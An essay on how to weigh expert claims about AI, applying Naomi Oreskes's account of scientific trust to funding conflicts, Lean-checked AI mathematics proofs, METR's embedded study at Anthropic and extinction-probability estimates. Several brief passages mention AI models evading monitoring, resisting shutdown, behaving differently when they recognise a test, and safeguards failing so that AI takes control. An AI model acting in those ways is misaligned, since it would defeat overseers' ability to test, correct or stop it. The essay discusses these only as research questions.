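Machine-learning researchers who dismiss the risk also have blind spots. Their field has the same shortage of women and much the same technical training, and in Field's survey most respondents knew little about instrumental convergence. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off the safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Such suspicion can spread through a department without anyone checking the arguments, just as belief can spread through a forum. Insularity is also a problem in AI ethics. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), members of a leading AI ethics conference complained that it was insular, and one urged colleagues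 to welcome people who do not know its specialised language.

Still, the sceptics are probably less alike than the safety researchers. Machine learning is a far larger field, spread over rival countries, companies and universities, and no single forum or group of donors unites it. But agreement within a large and varied group is good evidence only if its members have examined the question. Researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction without having read the arguments that it is real have at most what Hibbins calls a passive consensus.

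### Who pays, and what they gain

When an interested party has paid for research, Oreskes suggests that an editor might ask for an additional review, or that a reviewer might look harder at the study's design, where unconscious bias can enter. She does not tell readers to reject the research because of who paid for it.

Kuykendall's review of Oreskes's book gives an example of why funding matters even when the evidence looks good. Suppose scientists agreed, with supporting data, that second-hand smoke does not increase the risk of cancer, but all of them worked for tobacco companies. The claim would remain suspicious until scientists without tobacco money had confirmed it. However many industry scientists agreed, they would not be independent witnesses, because the same pressure could have led them all to the same mistake.

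Neither Oreskes nor Kuykendall applies this reasoning to AI, but it almost exactly fits an AI company's assurance that its own product is safe. It fits agreement among safety researchers less closely. Much of their funding has come from donors connected with effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and that donors in the same circle pay for programmes that train safety researchers. Unlike a cigarette maker, who profits when people doubt that smoking kills, a philanthropist does not make money when people believe in extinction risk. The donors' stake is ideological, but it can still influence which researchers get hired and which questions they study.

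The funding has also become more varied. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national programmes. Venture capitalists, who expect a return, have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Outsiders can allow for these interests only if they know about them. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to leave out or play down their links to effective altruism. If many people do this, readers lack the information they need to apply Oreskes's rule.

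AI companies can gain from doubt about the dangers of their products, because doubt delays regulation, as it did for the tobacco industry. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication, commenting mostly on how a paper would look and less on whether it was sound. Another former OpenAI researcher described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If both are right, the company's published research overrepresents good news.

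Critics say that companies gain from alarm as well. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. A product that might threaten humanity also sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. But anyone who dismisses reassurances as protecting sales and warnings as advertising can dismiss whatever a company says without learning whether it is true.

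It is more useful to ask whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. A company risks little by warning about a future superintelligence, but it could lose customers by admitting that its current model failed a safety test or by supporting a rule that would delay its next release. A safety researcher who reports that a danger is smaller than expected also speaks against their own interest. So did Transformer when it criticised the safety community's dependence on a few donors, since Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Speaking against one's own interest is evidence of sincerity, which removes one reason for distrust, but sincere people can be wrong, as the ape researchers were.

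### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Oreskes talked about AI in March 2025 on the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, an organisation that campaigns on the harms of technology. She advised listeners to ask who benefits from a claim, and treated technical expertise as necessary but not sufficient for judging AI. Ahmed goes further in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, saying that policymakers should turn to experts on AI's social aspects equally, if not first. That is sensible for predicting how a company or a government will behave, but a sociologist cannot say whether a new training method will work.

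Company researchers are often best placed to answer technical questions, because they see unreleased models and internal results. But their careers also depend on the success of what they are judging. Outsiders have much less information. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their largest systems.

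Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the leading models, but Transformer reports that some company employees have little more access than academics. When an employee predicts rapid progress, it therefore matters what that person has seen. People who expect a great deal from AI are probably also more likely to join an AI company, and once there they have reason to hope that its plans succeed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the staff's optimism comes from private evidence and how much they brought with them. Outside experts with access to the same internal evidence would offer a better test because they would not have the same stake.

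Outsiders can learn what AI company employees know only if those employees feel free to speak. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers to Transformer asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. He said the review also affects which projects researchers take on, since they see little point in spending time on work the company may not let them publish. A company can have good reasons to guard sensitive information, and one anonymous account cannot show how often researchers drop a project because they might not be able to publish it. But when a study is never carried out, outsiders cannot correct for its absence, and the public loses evidence from some of the people best able to provide it.

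## Vetting: how capability claims and risk claims are checked

Outsiders do not have to judge whether an AI company's staff are sincere when they can check a claim themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, and outsiders can check most of that claim. They can check very little of the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, which was that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Oreskes has assessed neither claim, but both can go through the process she describes, in which other experts look for faults, try to build on a result and correct it when it fails.

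### A proof that a computer can check

Waves can become extremely concentrated, but the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that this never lasts, so that at a typical moment they are far more spread out than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional version in 2019. Yang Liang (2026) reported for DoNews, a Chinese news site, that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that the company had a version of the proof in the programming language Lean the next day.

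Lean lets people write mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. To write a Lean proof, a person defines every term, states the theorem and sets out the argument. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, and readers who distrust OpenAI can run the file themselves. This check is stricter than peer review, where a tired referee may miss a gap.

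People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the paper announces. OpenAI released several hundred results on 6 October, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, a mathematics blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of those 290 did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, so the mistake would lie with readers who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean".

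A Lean file also cannot show how often a model fails. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 problems in the October batch were 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to its model, and that OpenAI had solved some of the 372 only in special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and his co-authors call normal at the frontier of mathematics. The claim that a model proved a theorem differs from the claim that it can usually solve similar problems, and checking the second claim requires a record of the model's failures.

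OpenAI released the local smoothing proof together with a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The disproof was also checked in Lean. Most computer scientists had believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. Oreskes counts attempts to build on a claim as a form of vetting, but these papers had not exposed the error because they worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true. OpenAI asked two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, to help lead efforts to verify and explain the disproof.

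Experts can now accept a result before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen presumes that OpenAI's solution to a problem he left open in 2016 is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he says he will need time to digest it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Lean shortens the part of vetting that finds errors, but it does much less to help a community work out what a result means.

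### Why a critic's agreement counts for more

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accuse AI companies of neglecting understanding. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the declaration on his blog on 11 September. The medallists condemn the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark, arguing that solving problems is only a means to insight and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain new methods or credit earlier work. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answers, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any individual to absorb. But the two sides do not dispute what AI can do. The medallists accept that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many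 fields of mathematics".

Agreement from critics is stronger evidence because they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would announce a breakthrough 90 per cent of the time when it had one and 45 per cent of the time when it was mistaken. Its announcement is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who started at even odds would become 67 per cent confident. If a hostile expert would concede a true claim 60 per cent of the time and a false one only 5 per cent, the concession is twelve times as likely if the claim is true, and the same reader, again starting at even odds, would become 92 per cent confident.

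The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, has behaved like the expert in this example. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems, and within days Bloom showed that the model had found solutions already in print. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time Bloom signed the companion paper in which mathematicians endorsed the proof, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts.

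The medallists are less clearly hostile witnesses. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in an OpenAI promotional video. The signatories also have some reason to rate AI's mathematical ability highly, since their warning would lose its urgency if AI were bad at mathematics. Their declaration predates the local smoothing proof by a month and supports only the general claim that AI can solve major problems. Still, they are judging work in their own field, and they gain nothing from flattering the companies they criticise.

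Mathematicians have also used this expertise to warn about risk. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences had written to its president about the speed of AI development. Tao supported the letter, but the organisers did not let him sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding him addresses Oreskes's worry about conflicts of interest, but not her worry about experts who speak outside their field. The signatories know how fast AI has improved at mathematics, but this does not qualify them to say whether it could escape human control.

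### Capabilities that are harder to measure

Most capability claims can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Whether AI tools make programmers faster, for instance, depends on the programmers and their work as well as on the tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied this in a 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The trial randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task, so a difference in speed was unlikely to arise because the tasks done with AI were easier or harder. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalls in *Science and speculation* (2026) that the tools of early 2025 seemed to make the developers a little slower.

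METR then tried to study the tools of late 2025, but the experiment failed because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on. The people and tasks that AI would help most were the most likely to be missing, so the trial would probably underestimate the benefit. The reluctance shows that developers had come to value the tools, but not how much faster they worked with them, since people may prefer a tool that makes a job less tiring without making it shorter.

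Oreskes advises waiting for other researchers to confirm a new result. The 2025 trial may have been sound, but the tools it tested were obsolete within months, and a replication with newer tools would have addressed a different question. Anyone who cited the trial in 2026 as evidence that AI slows programmers down was relying on a vetted claim about tools few people still used.

For its next major study, METR avoided this problem by sending staff to work inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified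 tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times, other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That reason is plausible, since a method for building AI faster would help reckless developers as much as careful ones. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts would help most with ambiguous evidence,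 and the redactions prevent other outside experts from interpreting it themselves.

The assessment was still worth more than the company's word. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed two, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's access let it catch a difference in emphasis that readers of the public version could not have noticed. OpenAI has since invited METR and three other outside evaluators to work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If several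 evaluators study the same evidence and agree, readers will have less need to rely on any one of them.

Commentators can also turn a careful estimate into a bolder one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps less than a year away. He may be right, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks up to October. The extrapolation adds the assumption that the acceleration will continue and extend to less well-defined work, which METR could not vet during its weeks at Anthropic.

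### What a working product proves

Susan Lindee, a historian of science and one of the commentators in *Why Trust Science?*, suggests that scientists could regain trust by pointing to technology and its ties to science. People who doubt scientists still rely on devices that science made possible. In her account, scientists who developed weapons during the Cold War wanted to keep science untainted and so presented it as separate from technology.

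Oreskes replies that most Americans do not distrust science in general, only particular findings that conflict with their religious or political beliefs, and that a working telephone will not change their minds about those. She also objects that Lindee confuses usefulness with truth. A device can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, and aeroplanes flew although some theories implied that they could not.

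Lindee's proposal works better for AI capability claims than Oreskes's reply might suggest. The claim that a model can write working software is about usefulness, so the working software proves it. But the software does not prove the developers' theory of why the model works, or their views on whether a more powerful successor would obey them. This is true of both alarming and reassuring theories. A company that was right about how capable its models would become may still be wrong about the danger.

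Safety is also harder to demonstrate than ability, because one success shows that a system can do something, but no number of successes shows that it will never do something else. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes this difference central to its argument for stricter standards in safety research. Such standards would be demanding. If a system behaves well in *n* independent trials, an observer can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take roughly three million clean trials, and even these would be weak evidence if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

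### Taking the 5 per cent apart

The same checks give very different results for the two claims.

| Check | Local smoothing proof | 5 per cent chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim exact? | Yes, Lean requires a definition of every term | No, the survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment |
| Can outsiders repeat the check? | Yes, by running the proof in Lean | They can repeat the survey, but this checks opinions, not the risk |
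| What would reveal an error? | A faulty step, or a theorem that does not match the conjecture | No single observation |
| Do critics accept it? | Critics of AI companies accept that AI can solve major problems | Critics reject both the number and the way of obtaining it |

The best-known critics of such numbers are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and analogies such as the extinction of other animals are too loose. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgment, which deserves weight if the forecaster has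 a good record on similar questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have such a record for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives an unprecedented disaster a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.5 per cent. If the disaster does not happen, a common scoring rule that squares the error gives them penalties of 0.0025 and 0.000025. Both penalties are so small that it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell which forecaster was better, and no such series exists for extinction. This objection applies equally to confident estimates near zero, so it shows that the number is unreliable but not that the danger is small.

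Parts of the extinction claim can still be tested. For AI to take permanent control, developers would have to build systems capable of it, the systems would have to pursue goals nobody intended, safeguards would have to fail, and institutions would have to respond too late. Disagreements about these four steps compound. Someone who gives each step a 30 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.8 per cent overall, while someone who gives each 70 per cent gets 24 per cent. Evidence on a single step could bring the two closer together even if they never agreed on a total.

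Researchers can measure how much AI accelerates AI research, as METR did. They can also test whether current models evade monitoring or resist being switched off, if they include the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from many studies. Events have settled some older disputes. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and developers have done all three. But experiments on current systems cannot establish what a much more capable system would do, and nobody can test in advance whether a loss of control would be permanent.

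Safety researchers have done little independent checking, even of claims they can test. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample was small enough that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so they met Oreskes's standard of humility more often than her standard of vetting.

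### Acting before the checks are finished

Cotra accepts much of this criticism and worries about its implications. She compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because strict rules protect everyone from biased judges. Preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance), replication and peer review similarly protect everyone from biased scientists. Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger from AI, but she sympathises with their demand for scientific evidence. If governments relaxed that demand, she expects vaccine bans would be a more likely result than thoughtful AI regulation.

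Strict rules delay consensus. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. She thinks there may not be that much time with AI, and that conservative norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She proposes keeping the norms and speeding up the research. She hopes that experiments, arguments and successful predictions can produce enough agreement to justify serious technical standards before it is too late.

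Arrhenius is a favourable example because he turned out to be right. A fair test of slow norms would also count the speculative claims they rightly kept out of policy. Edward Clarke's theory about educated women was also speculative, and doctors who accepted it without waiting for evidence did harm. Cotra's argument is stronger where it depends on how fast AI changes. When tools change faster than researchers can finish a trial, as they did in METR's follow-up, waiting for the usual standard of proof may mean never having relevant proof.

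Oreskes's version of Pascal's wager, which weighs the two possible mistakes, offers a way to decide in the meantime. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a loss worth 10,000. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.02 per cent, so it is justified whether the risk is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A measure with the same effect that costs 1,000 units, such as a long halt to AI development, is worth taking only if the risk is above 20 per cent. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey would reject it, and the median attendee at the 2026 safety summit would accept it. Cheap precautions can therefore be justified despite Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, but drastic ones need a better estimate than anyone has. Treating extinction as an infinite loss does not avoid the problem, because any measure that might reduce the risk would then seem justified, whatever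 it costs.

The wager also requires people to agree on what counts as a loss. In another commentary in Oreskes's book, the climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and his colleague Martin Kowarsch point out that agreement on science does not produce agreement on policy, which also depends on values. Their example is the first Trump administration, which they say accepted climate science but still rejected measures to limit warming. Oreskes concedes the point but answers that scientists can at least tell people what will happen if they do nothing. AI researchers cannot yet do this as climate scientists can, so people disagree about both facts and values when it comes to AI.

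This kind of uncertainty is easy to exploit. In the Your Undivided Attention episode *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), Oreskes says that industries called for more research to postpone regulation, and that scientists readily went along because they like doing research and there is always more to learn. One of the hosts told her that OpenAI had responded to departing employees' safety concerns by endorsing a "science-based" approach to AI risk. Oreskes said such language makes her a little nervous because it could be an excuse to delay regulation, but that she would need to know who was using it and what they meant. One way to find out is to ask what evidence would persuade them to act. Someone with an honest doubt can usually name a result that would change their mind, while a company trying to delay regulation has reason to keep asking for more research.

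Oreskes recommends starting with the least regulation likely to work and revising it later. Her model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose negotiators knew the science was incomplete and allowed for stricter or looser limits as evidence came in. This approach suits harms that build up gradually and that people can measure, such as AI-assisted fraud. It suits extinction less well, because nobody could tighten the rule afterwards, so a revisable rule would have to respond to earlier signs, such as a sharp acceleration in AI research.

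Scientists in many countries could measure the ozone layer, but the companies that a rule would restrict hold the best evidence on AI research. Anthropic already has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A law that imposed tighter restrictions at such a threshold would need an outside evaluator with enough access to tell when a model had crossed it and the freedom to report that.
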